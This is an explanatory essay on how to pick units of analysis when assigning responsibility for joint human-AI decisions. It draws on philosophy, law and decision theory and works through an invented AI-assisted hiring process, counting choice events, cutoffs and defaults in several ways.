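# Units of analysis for attributing responsibility in joint human-AI decisions

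## Why responsibility needs a unit, and the example used throughout

A joint decision is an outcome that depends on selections or outputs from both a person and an AI system. For example, a doctor treats a patient after software flags a scan, or a bank officer refuses a loan that a model scored badly. When such an outcome does harm, victims, courts and employers ask who is responsible. To answer, an investigator must first choose a unit of analysis, which is the countable thing to which they attach responsibility. It may be one choice, one case from start to finish, or a whole process that produces hundreds of cases. Choosing a different unit can change the verdict even when nobody disputes the facts.

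One proposal defines the unit by what an observer can record, namely who selected which option, when, and from what set. A more familiar approach in philosophy relies instead on the chooser's intentions and deliberation.

In this invented example, a company runs five hiring rounds with 200 applicants each. In each round, an AI system ranks the applicants and shows a recruiter the top 20, each with a recommendation to interview or reject. The recruiter interviews 10 of them, and a manager hires one. A human had earlier set the cutoff at 20.

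Suppose the applicant at rank 21 in the first round asks who is responsible. The answer depends on whether the applicant means the rank, the rule that kept rank 21 off the recruiter's screen, or the fact that somebody else got the job. The AI system produced the rank. A human who may never have heard of the applicant set the rule. The manager picked the person who got the job, but only from the people the recruiter had interviewed, so the manager never turned this applicant down. If the complaint is that five rounds in a row went to the same sort of candidate, the pattern can only be seen by looking at the rounds together.

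### Actor A is responsible for occurrence O

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, reduce claims of this kind to the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O." The form leaves the actor, the occurrence and the sense of "responsible" to be filled in.

Porter and colleagues sort occurrences into seven types. Three are the decisions, actions and omissions of AI systems, which they mark with an asterisk to distinguish them from the human kind. Three more are the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions. The seventh is a consequence, such as a collision or an injury. At the invented company, the ranking is an asterisked decision, the cutoff is a human decision, and the applicant's lost chance is a consequence.

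The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution, but some combinations of actor and type of responsibility make no sense. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot be legally responsible, because no legal system recognises them as legal persons, or morally responsible, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most philosophers also deny that AI systems can be morally responsible, but on the different grounds that they lack freedom, higher-level intentionality and the ability to act on reasons.

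How investigators describe an occurrence affects whether they can find anyone responsible for it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) gives the example of a massive oil spill. He argues that if investigators ask who caused the environmental harm, they may find no individual who meets a strict test of causation. They have a better chance of finding individuals if they ask who caused the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Thompson makes a related complaint about the official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its report contains lines such as "information was not shared", which do not identify the people who did not share it, though anyone redesigning the offices that failed would need to know.

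Even when an event is well described, different people can be responsible for different features of it. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, imagine an economics department choosing among Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The committee's vote ends in a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. On their account, a person is responsible for a feature of the outcome if they causally contributed to it and could have acted in a way less likely to bring it about. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the new colleague's field, because that vote helped produce the tie, and so the hiring of a social choice theorist, and the member could have voted for Charlie instead. The same member is not responsible for the department's hiring a man, because no other vote would have made that less likely. The member who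 voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the field, and only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. They prove that, under general conditions, a procedure without a dictator can exclude outcomes for which nobody is responsible only if it allows responsibility to fragment. The proof assumes autonomous choosers who understand their situation, so it does not apply directly to a recruiter paired with ranking software. But the committee example gives reason to doubt that "the hire" is one thing with one set of responsible parties.

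Dividing a decision into small units has a drawback. Buddeberg warns that we can isolate individual actions only "somewhat artificially" from the facts, wishes and convictions around them. She allows that isolating them may work in highly standardised situations, and a hiring process with a fixed cutoff is a fairly good candidate. Even there, she thinks, asking about people's intentions and reasons can turn what looked like a simple action into a complex of actions.

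### Four senses of "responsible"

The remaining blank is the sense of the word. Porter and colleagues take four senses from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the most general kind. A is causally responsible for O if A was a cause of O, even if it was not the only cause or the most important one. Porter and colleagues suggest using the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. If a recruiter sees only what the system displays, a rank of 21 and a cutoff of 20 are together enough to keep an applicant out of view, but neither is enough alone. So the AI system and the person who set the cutoff are both causally responsible for the recruiter's not seeing the application.

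Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The recruiter's role is to pick people to interview. An AI system can have tasks in this sense but, according to Porter and colleagues, no duties. They add that a role should be practically achievable, unlike that of a driver who must take over instantly from an automated car. Similarly, a recruiter who receives only 20 of the 200 applications could not fulfil a duty to read them all.

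Legal liability is exposure to punishment or an order to pay compensation. The company might owe damages to an applicant it unlawfully excluded. In the tort of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Most criminal offences require a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.

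Moral responsibility makes someone a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for reasons. Porter and colleagues divide it into attributability and accountability. An occurrence is attributable to A if A caused it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If A also fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people owe one another, then A is accountable and so open to blame. A manager who passes over the best interviewee out of personal dislike meets both sets of conditions.

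Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it, though people often infer one from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without being the kind of agent whom anyone should blame, and an adult can cause an explosion by flipping a switch with no reason to expect one. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but not sufficient for either. Practitioners worry enough about the mistaken inference that NHS England, in guidance on patient safety incidents, advised investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether. Porter and colleagues think that remembering the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions would ease this worry without giving up the causal analysis.

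### Responsibility gaps and many hands

A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no party meets the chosen conditions of responsibility. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the premise that a responsible person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. This causes little trouble with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what the machine does if it works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

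Machines that learn during use make it harder to hold an operator, programmer or manufacturer responsible. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it crosses, estimates how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. In another of his cases, an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. Matthias argues that the manufacturer is not responsible because it could not have predicted this.

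In a footnote to the lift case, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without proper warning of the dangers, but he sets this aside as "a different point". The sale and the half-hour wait are different occurrences, though the wait followed from the sale. There may be a responsibility gap for the wait but not for the sale, so whether a gap exists depends partly on which one is the unit of analysis.

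The problem of many hands is older and can arise without machines. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), observed that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one official because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* discusses a sharper definition by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors, under which the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual in it responsible. Finding the people who made mistakes does not always solve the problem. In his later article, Thompson points out that even after investigators have blamed everyone they fairly can, the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed anything the individuals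 did.

AI systems make both problems worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, list the parties to one automated car journey: the driver, the carmaker, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company, other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards body, a traffic regulator and a licensing agency. Learning also makes the car's behaviour harder to predict, and opaque models make it harder to explain, so each party may have a legitimate excuse. AI agents that delegate to other AI agents add a further layer. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator agent that assigns work to sub-agents. The orchestrator has nominal authority but little view of how the sub-agents reason, while the sub-agents have operational control but no wider context.

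Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame before learning machines did. They also think there are four gaps rather than one. There may be no one to blame, people may be unable to explain their own AI-assisted actions to one another, public bodies may be unable to explain theirs to citizens, and those who build or use a system may not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm.

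*Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) divides writers on the responsibility gap into those who think nobody can bridge it, those who think designers and users can, and those who deny it exists. On blame, Khomkhunsorn sides with the last group, arguing that partial or indirect control is enough to make a human responsible. Some writers in the second group treat the human and the AI system together as "a unit" that can bear responsibility. This changes who is responsible, but one would still have to specify the occurrence the pair is responsible for.

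Investigators can also err in the other direction and assign all responsibility to the nearest human. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues cite the case as an example of a "liability sink". The driver's failure to intervene came last and was easy to see. Investigators who take the final human act as their only unit of analysis will tend to blame only that person.

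### Two accounts of what a decision is

If the occurrence is to be a decision, one needs to know what counts as a decision, and here there are two broad answers.

On the mental-state account, a decision is, or requires, an inner state or act. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, describes a widely held version on which deciding is a momentary intentional action. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes it as actively forming an intention, as distinct from the deliberation that precedes it. Shepherd's example is the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot with six seconds left in a 1987 final and decided not to take it. Many philosophers hold that the control relevant to responsibility is primarily control over decisions. A minority, including Galen Strawson, think that an intention usually arises without the agent actively forming it, but they also place the decision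 in the mind. On this account, the manager at the invented company has decided once they form the intention to hire someone, even if no offer has gone out. The software's ranking is a decision only if the software has inner states of the right kind.

On the behavioural account, an observer identifies decisions by choice events, roughly the visible selection of one option where at least two were open. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations work, used the word "selection" in *Administrative Behavior* "without any implication of a conscious or deliberate process". Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, define decisions as selections among possible alternatives at a choice point, and apply the definition to humans, machines and the two working together. The software's ranking, the recruiter's invitations and the manager's hire all count as decisions on this account,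 and an auditor could list each with its time, chooser and options. It is less clear how many decisions the auditor should list, because, as Waters and colleagues acknowledge, there is no standard method for counting the decisions a system makes, and one can often divide up its choice points in more than one way.

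## Defining a decision as an observable choice

At any moment a person could physically do many things, and some process narrows these to the one the person actually does. In a passage that Waters and colleagues quote, Simon calls this process a "choice" or a "decision" interchangeably, whether or not it is deliberate. In *Administrative Behavior* he also counts, among the possible actions, those open to people the chooser has influence or authority over. So the person who set the cutoff at 20 in the hiring example was selecting, among other things, what the recruiter would be able to do.

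Simon's definition applies to software as easily as to people, but it is far too broad. James, in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, imagines a diner who reads a menu and points to a dish. The diner makes dozens of eye movements while reading, and muscles in the trunk keep the body upright as the arm moves. James regards each of these movements as a choice, because the diner's body could have moved in many other ways. Anyone auditing a hiring process needs a way to exclude the recruiter's eye movements without having to ask again what the recruiter consciously deliberated about.

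### Choice points and the choices made there

Waters and colleagues point out that in ordinary speech "decision" can mean a situation in which someone can take only one of two or more available paths, as in "You have an important decision to make," or the path the person took, as in "She made a good decision." They call the situation a choice point and mostly keep "decision" for the choice made there.

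An auditor can use this distinction to keep the record manageable by first listing the choice points it covers, such as each screen on which the recruiter can press "interview" or "reject", and then looking for the selection at each one. A glance from the applicant's name to the rank is still a selection in Simon's sense, but it doesn't happen at a listed choice point. Waters and colleagues accept that such a list is partly stipulated. How finely to divide a process into choice points is a separate problem, which affects how many choices the process contains.

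A choice event is the observable selection of one option at a choice point, together with when it was made, who made it and what the options were. The options matter because one can criticise a choice point without criticising the choice. If the software ranked the best applicants below 20th place and so left them off the recruiter's list, the recruiter may have chosen as well as anyone could from those who remained.

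Listing the choice points also settles a smaller ambiguity. Pressing "interview" and sending the invitation email are different acts, and someone might do the first without the second. Waters and colleagues note that ethicists often care about this gap between a choice and the actions that follow from it, but they think it causes no trouble once the choice points are explicit. The email is a consequence if the auditor lists only the button press, and a second choice point if the auditor lists both.

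### A stricter definition from decision theory

Defining a decision as "a choice between alternatives" is too loose for some purposes. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers who study people working with AI advice often conclude that people decide badly, yet have little agreement on what a decision is. They propose a definition for controlled experiments, drawn from statistical decision theory and information economics, in which a decision problem has five elements. In their example, a person sees an AI prediction about a flight and must say whether to book it.

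- The uncertain state is the fact that the person doesn't know, here whether the flight will be delayed.
- The signal is the information the person sees, here the details of the flight and the AI prediction.
- The data-generating model gives the probability of each combination of signal and state, so it fixes how much the signal reveals about delays.
- The action space is the set of available responses, here to book or not to book.
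- The scoring rule gives a number to each action in each state.

With these in place, one can work out the best response. Write $v$ for the signal, $\theta$ for the state and $\pi$ for the data-generating model. A rational agent who sees $v$ should believe each state to the degree

$$q(\theta) = \frac{\pi(v,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(v,\theta')}$$

and then take the action with the highest expected score. In one version of the example, booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late, while not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If the probability of delay is $q$, booking has an expected score of $0.5 - 1.5q$ and not booking has an expected score of $-0.5 + 1.3q$. Booking is therefore better whenever the chance of delay is below about 36%.

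A decision is good here if it is the best response to the available information, whatever its outcome. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast. That decision isn't wrong just because no rain falls.

A task presents a decision problem if the state of the world is uncertain and the quality of responses can be scored in the same way for everyone. Many things that people call decisions fail the second condition. Someone picking a film for the evening chooses from a set of options, but no fact about the world would let an observer score every viewer's pick as better or worse. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and set aside seven because they asked only for perceptions, such as whether a system seemed fair, or for subjective reactions to things like music and films.

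An experiment about voting can also fail to show how well people decide. Hullman and colleagues imagine one in which participants see election forecasts and say whether they would vote. Each participant earns an extra $0.25 whenever their candidate wins a simulated election, but their responses don't affect the result. Voting costs nothing and doesn't change the payment, so neither response is better, and the researchers have no basis for saying that one way of displaying forecasts leads to better voting decisions. If they charged $0.25 for voting, the best response would be never to vote. Outside the laboratory, people may vote to feel like good citizens, a motive that an experiment can't easily reproduce.

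To conclude that people chose badly, researchers must also have given participants enough information for a rational agent to find the best response. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions from all 39 of the remaining experiments, but only seven experiments gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some.

The recruiter's choice in the hiring example would probably not meet Hullman and colleagues' definition either. The uncertain state is presumably whether the applicant would do the job well, and the company never finds this out about the people it rejects. Nor has anyone told the recruiter how to weigh missing an excellent applicant against wasting an interview. But a rejected applicant can still ask who turned them down. If a choice needed a scoring rule before anyone could be responsible for it, a company could escape responsibility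 by never saying what it wants from a hire. Hullman and colleagues don't offer their definition for assigning responsibility. It is useful for judging whether a choice was good given what the chooser knew, while the looser definition is better for establishing that somebody made a choice.

### Deciding as forming an intention

Neither definition mentions intentions, but Mele holds that to decide is to form an intention. In his chapter in *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020), edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims, he distinguishes intentions to act now, such as clicking a "save" button, from intentions to act later, such as flying to Brussels in three days. If the manager at the invented company settles on a candidate on Monday and makes the offer on Thursday, the decision in Mele's sense happens on Monday and the choice event on Thursday.

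Even in a laboratory, it is difficult to tell when someone makes a mental decision. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wished and to report when they first became aware of the urge or decision to move. Electrical activity in the brain began to rise about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but people reported becoming aware only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of it. Mele thinks the early activity may be something else, such as an urge, preparation for movement or imagining the movement, and that the decision may come later.

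The interpretation of a later experiment by Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman depends on how a decision is defined. Using electrodes inside the brain, they could predict people's movements with more than 80% accuracy from activity 700 milliseconds before the reported moment of awareness. Mele notes that a researcher who identifies decisions with conscious urges will say they predicted a decision before it happened. Someone who allows unconscious decisions can describe the same result as detecting a decision the person had already made, but both would agree on when the person pressed the key.

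How people control what they decide is also a puzzle. Shepherd observes that before deciding, people usually intend only to decide what to do, and this intention does not guide them toward any particular option. This lends support to Strawson's view that intentions usually arise without the agent actively forming them. Shepherd argues instead that control comes from skilled deliberation and from how the agent directs attention.

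The philosopher Richard Holton also treats choosing as an act, but he distinguishes it from judging what is best. His lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare separate four stages: deliberating, deciding that an action is best, deciding to do it, and doing it. Deciding that an action is best produces only a belief, while deciding to do it produces an intention. According to the review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks people often choose without having judged any option best, usually because they lack the time or resources to find out which is. In *The Act of Choice*, he argues that a person's earlier beliefs and desires don't determine the choice, but that choosing still differs from random picking because people often use abilities that help them choose well.

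Vierkant (2018), in *Choice in a two systems world*, discusses Holton's example of a firefighter who sees nothing alarming about a small fire but has a strong sense that he must get out. He leaves, and minutes later the house collapses. Holton says that in such cases people pick an option they have no conscious reason to prefer, influenced by information they hold unconsciously. Vierkant objects that the firefighter's hunch is conscious, so the choice doesn't feel arbitrary. He proposes instead that choosing is a way of managing one's own thinking, for instance by attending to a question or refusing to reopen it.

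A log of button presses would not settle these questions, because it contains only Holton's fourth stage. A recruiter who agonised and one who followed a hunch would leave the same record. James distinguishes decisions, which are private mental phenomena, from choices, which involve actions that others can observe. In these terms, Simon's theory and that of Waters and colleagues are about choices, while Mele's is about decisions. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but people still have to decide whether responsibility should depend on states of mind.

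Looking only at observable selections misses part of how people decide. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that a person can commit to an intention, revise it or withhold it without moving, and that generative AI may influence people at this stage. An observer can't log these mental steps but can record the circumstances in which the person chose, so a useful record has to contain more than the option taken.

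### What a record of a choice event must contain

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$. $X$ is the set of options, and $d$ is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that an outside evaluator does not count as part of what the chooser gets. Their examples include the time of the choice, the way the options appear, a label marking one option as the status quo, and a prominent default. People sometimes choose differently from the same $X$ when $d$ changes. A record of only the options and the result would make these people look inconsistent and hide the effect of whoever arranged how the options appeared.

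Bernheim and Rangel want to evaluate people's welfare without guessing at their underlying aims, so they work only with what people choose in each situation. Roughly, they say someone unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if that person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Their method serves a different purpose from assigning responsibility but needs the same kind of data.

They also suggest distinguishing an option's own features from the circumstances of choosing it by imagining that somebody else makes the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, but the buyer's having chosen it a day in advance is a fact about the act of choosing, and it changes once another person chooses. In hiring, an applicant's qualifications belong to the option because they stay the same whether the recruiter or the software chooses. If the recruiter reached that applicant last, at the end of a long afternoon,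 that belongs to the circumstances.

A record of a choice event needs seven entries. Four of them, the chooser, the time, the option set and the option taken, come directly from the definition. If software has already narrowed the option set, the record should also refer to the larger set, so that it doesn't conceal what the software removed. For example, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that starts with every possible action, selects a smaller set, and lets the human choose only from that set.

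The information shown is the signal in Hullman and colleagues' sense, and without it nobody can say whether the chooser responded sensibly. The default is what happens if the chooser does nothing, or what the screen has already filled in. The last entry is reversibility, meaning who can undo the choice and until when. Bernheim and Rangel don't list it, but Waters and colleagues focus on decisions partly because they are points where someone can revise or correct what a system does. An auditor therefore needs to know how long that was possible.

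The following record of one choice in the first hiring round adds some details to the example, including a screen that preselects whatever the software recommends.

| Entry | One choice by the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Chooser | The recruiter, using their own account |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 |
| Option set | Interview or reject the applicant at rank 14; the software and the cutoff had already removed 180 of the 200 applicants |
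| Option taken | Interview |
| Information shown | The application, the rank and the software's recommendation to reject |
| Default | Reject |
| Reversibility | The recruiter can change the answer until invitations go out at 17:00 |

The recruiter went against both the recommendation and the default. At 10:42 it is too early to call this an override, which is a final human choice that departs from the AI system's recommendation. It is an override if the answer still stands at 17:00. A complaint from the applicant at rank 21 would need a separate record of the choice to set the cutoff.

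### Hard cases

Suppose the company requires exactly ten interviews and locks each answer as soon as the recruiter gives it. The recruiter has rejected ten of the first nineteen applicants, so the twentieth must get an interview. The recruiter presses "interview", and the press looks like any other in the log. It is not a choice event, because a choice point needs at least two available options and here there is only one. If the recruiter could still change an earlier answer, there would be an alternative and the press would count. A visible "reject" button that only returns an error message does not add an option.

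An alternative can be unpleasant and still be available. If the manager threatens to fire the recruiter for rejecting a friend's son, the recruiter can still reject him. Simon's test is what the chooser could physically do, so interviewing the son is a choice event. The threat may well excuse the recruiter from blame for that choice, but it doesn't mean that there was no choice.

Omissions are harder to handle because there are countless things the recruiter is not doing at any moment, such as telephoning the applicant at rank 130, and recording them all would be absurd. But some omissions matter, and decision theory treats them like any other option. In the medical example in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), the doctor can perform an invasive biopsy or not, and each option has its own payoff.

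To record inaction as a choice, an observer needs something that marks the choice point. Mele's chapter in the collection by Feltz and colleagues describes an experiment in which Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller played a tone and asked people either to tap a key at once or to make no movement, tapping about half the time. After the tone, doing nothing is one of two responses, so the experimenters can record it. Without the tone, there would be no particular moment at which the person failed to tap. In an office, a deadline can mark the choice point. If an application is on the recruiter's screen and the recruiter could act on it until 17:00, then leaving it untouched at 17:00 is a choice event.

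Under this definition, a recruiter who decides not to answer and one who forgets produce the same choice event, although Mele would say that only the first made a decision. The record can show whether the recruiter ever opened the application, which helps a little, but it can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a lapse of attention. Anyone who wants to blame the recruiter needs other evidence.

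Accepting a default counts as a choice event. If the screen preselects "reject" and the recruiter presses "submit", the recruiter has taken one of two open options. If rejection takes effect automatically at 17:00, the recruiter's silence counts for the same reason as other omissions with a deadline. In both cases, somebody chose earlier to make rejection the default, which is a separate choice event with its own chooser. An auditor who left out the default would see a long run of rejections by the recruiter and might miss the person who made rejection the easiest option.

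A habitual click also counts as a decision, though Holton would disagree. On his view, as Vierkant explains it, people who simply know what they prefer select the action automatically, without a separate act of choice. By the fifth round, a recruiter who has learned to agree with the software might press "reject" this way for most of the applicants it recommends rejecting. It would be strange to say that the recruiter made a choice only about the applicants they hesitated over, since both buttons were available each time. Counting habitual clicks also makes the habit visible, because the recorded times might show that each rejection took two seconds. The definition doesn't settle whether such a click amounts to real human review.

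The remaining case is an AI output that nobody acts on. Suppose the software ranks 200 applicants overnight, and the company cancels the round before anyone looks at the ranking. Simon's wording seems to exclude the ranking, since he describes alternatives narrowing to the one that is acted out. Waters and colleagues would count it as a decision. They divide the life of an AI system into five stages, and they place the decisions a model presents as output in a different stage from the decisions people and systems make when they apply that output.

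Their approach is more useful here. The ranking is a choice event with the software as chooser, because the software produced one of many orderings it could have produced. It is not part of a joint decision, because no outcome depended on it. If the recruiter had read the ranking and ignored it, the ranking would also appear in the recruiter's record as information shown.

The software's ranking can count as a decision even if the same applications would always lead to it, as is often the case. In the definition, "available" means only that the ordering is among those the software can produce, not that it could have produced a different one from identical inputs. The same standard applies to people, since Simon counts whatever is physically possible for the actor, whether or not the actor's beliefs and habits made one option certain.

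## Where one decision ends and the next begins

In the first round of the hiring example, 200 people apply and one gets the job. An auditor who counts hires finds one decision, made by the manager, and so attributes no decisions to the AI.

Counting applicants gives a different answer. The ranking and the cutoff at 20 eliminated 180 people before anyone read their applications. The recruiter rejected 10 of the remaining 20, and the manager hired one of the last 10 and rejected the other nine. By this count, the ranking and cutoff settled 90% of the outcomes, and the recruiter and the manager settled 5% each.

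The auditor could also count choice events, the recorded selections at choice points. The software produces one ranking and 20 recommendations. The humans set one cutoff, give 20 answers about interviews and pick one person to hire. That makes 43 choice events, of which 21 are the software's. But the ranking gives each of the 200 applicants a place, and an auditor who counts each place as a separate event would attribute 220 of 242 events to the software.

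| What the auditor counts | Total | The software's part |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | 1 | 0 |
| Applicants' outcomes | 200 | 180 (90%), together with the cutoff |
| Choice events, with the ranking as one | 43 | 21 (49%) |
| Choice events, with each place in the ranking as one | 242 | 220 (91%) |

The facts are the same in every row. The rows differ in what the auditor counts and in grain, which is how finely the auditor divides the process into choice events.

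The software alone doesn't account for the 180 eliminations, because a human chose the cutoff. That person set how many applications would go unread but didn't choose which ones, which the software's ranking determined. With a cutoff of $k$, the share of applications that nobody reads is $(200-k)/200$, which is 90% at a cutoff of 20, 75% at 50 and zero at 200. Counting the cutoff as a choice event only lowers the software's share of those events from 50% to 49%. The cutoff matters more in the count by applicants, where it turns 180 outcomes that looked like the software's work into joint decisions.

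An auditor can easily miss the cutoff. Waters and colleagues point out that one can count a system's choices over an hour, over one run of a task, or over every task it could perform. If a human set the cutoff in January and the audit covers only the first round, in March, the human choice falls outside the audit period. An audit that starts in January and covers all five rounds includes that choice and the 900 of 1,000 applicants it affected.

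### One action or many?

Philosophers have debated a single-person version of this problem. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, traces it to a question from G. E. M. Anscombe. A man moves his arm, and by doing so operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. Has he performed four actions or one? Anscombe thought he had performed one action, with four descriptions. Donald Davidson said the same of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler.

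The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that, on Davidson's view, an action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In his example, a man intentionally flips a switch and unintentionally alerts a prowler, and the two are the same action. People can also stretch the description of an action to include its consequences, which Joel Feinberg called the "accordion effect". Suppose the recruiter presses "reject", which turns down an applicant and leaves nobody over 50 on the shortlist. Anscombe and Davidson would count this as one action, and whether the recruiter meant to exclude older people is a question about one of its descriptions.

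Alvin Goldman, by contrast, held that two acts are the same only if they involve the same agent, the same property and the same time. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, so on this view they are different acts. He also argued that if they were one act, the "by" relation between them should hold in both directions. But John turns on the light by flipping the switch, and he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light.

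In place of identity, Goldman proposed that one act "generates" another, and he distinguished four ways in which this happens:

- An act can generate another through its effects, as flipping the switch generates turning on the light.
- A convention can do the work, as when putting an arm out of a car window counts as signalling a turn.
- The circumstances can do it. If George has just jumped six feet, jumping three inches further generates outjumping George.
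- A fuller description can pick out a further act, so that running a mile generates running it at eight miles an hour.

Pressing "reject" would generate rejecting the applicant by convention, since the company's rules make the one count as the other.

Pfeifer defends Anscombe and Davidson, and tries to show that two acts can each be done by doing the other. In his example, a driver who has infiltrated a subversive group needs to reach a hidden button above the car window without making his passengers suspicious, so he signals a turn. A bystander teaching a visitor the rules of the road can say that the driver signals by raising his arm. The driver's colleagues, who are watching for him to reach the button, can say that he raises his arm by signalling. If both are right, Goldman's account implies that each act generates the other, which it forbids.

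This dispute explains part of the gap between counting hires and counting applicants. When the manager picks one person out of ten, Goldman's test yields ten acts, because hiring one candidate and rejecting each of the other nine are ten different properties. Davidson would see one act with ten descriptions. Ulatowski's *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* (2008) attributes to Irving Thalberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson a middle position in which some acts are sequences that include a bodily movement and some of its effects. On that view, rejecting an applicant might begin with a click at 10:42 and include the letter that goes out at 17:00.

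Whether conduct counts as one action or several can matter in court. Pfeifer quotes Monroe Beardsley on a newspaper report about a woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar in New Jersey. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possession offenses could each deserve their own punishment if they were not distinct actions.

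Carl Ginet thought the philosophical dispute over how to count actions was merely verbal. He expected ordinary speech to give every theory some support, and he held that reasons for preferring a precise rule are reasons for deciding what to mean by "an action". Ulatowski tested people outside philosophy and found that how they count actions seems to depend on whether the consequences are good or bad. His cases did not involve AI, but the result is a concern for investigations of harmful decisions, because an investigator who starts counting after learning of the harm may divide the same events differently from one who settled the rule beforehand.

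The behavioural account counts choice points, so it can leave the metaphysics of decisions open. A manager who picks one name from a list of ten faces one choice point, but would face up to ten if she had to mark each candidate "hire" or "reject" on a separate screen. This is a little awkward, since redesigning the screen can change the count without changing who gets the job.

### Counting rules for AI systems

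Waters and colleagues need to count decisions because they want to score systems by the share of decisions that meet an ethical standard, such as being transparent. Without a fixed counting rule, a company could easily raise its score by adding a hundred trivial decisions that meet the standard. The scoring formula allows bigger decisions to carry more weight, but normally each decision counts as one.

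They sort the decisions made with and by AI systems into five stages:

1. Humans select the type of model and the data.
2. Humans and AI build or train the model.
3. The model processes an input internally.
4. The model presents an output.
5. Humans and AI apply the output.

In the hiring example, choosing which past hiring records to train on belongs to the first stage, the ranking to the fourth, and the recruiter's and manager's choices to the fifth. The cutoff is harder to place because it governs how people apply the ranking, but a human set it before the ranking existed. An auditor who looks only at the last two stages leaves out whoever chose the records, even if those records are the reason the software ranks one sort of candidate higher.

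Decisions are hardest to count in the third stage. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and each question is a fairly natural choice point. For a neural network, Waters and colleagues offer several options, including counting each node's activation as a decision, or counting the connection weights and activation functions as well. Either way, a large network makes an enormous number of "micro-decisions", each of which may matter very little.

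If an auditor compared these with the recruiter's 20 answers, the software's share would be nearly 100%. But that comparison would use two different rules, since it wouldn't count the neurons that fire in the recruiter's head. Waters and colleagues suggest counting only outputs, which they think is enough for most ethical questions, including those about fairness, benefits and harms. Internal decisions matter more when someone wants to know how transparent the system is.

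They also sketch a count based on information, in which a yes-or-no output counts as one bit and an output with more possible values counts as $P \cdot D/2$, where $P$ is the number of possible choices and $D$ is their diversity. They mention Claude Shannon's standard measure as an alternative, and it is easier to apply here. It assigns $\log_2 P$ bits to a selection from $P$ equally likely options. The manager's pick from ten people then carries about 3.3 bits, and the recruiter's 20 yes-or-no answers carry 20. Selecting which 20 of 200 applicants reach the screen carries about 90 bits, so the software's share of the total is about 80%, leaving aside its recommendations. If the auditor instead counts the order of all 200 applicants, the ranking carries about 1,245 bits and the software's share rises to 98%.

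Most of those extra bits concern the order of applicants whom nobody will see, and it makes no difference to anyone whether one of them comes 150th or 151st. Bits measure how many alternatives a selection ruled out, which is a poor guide to how much the selection mattered.

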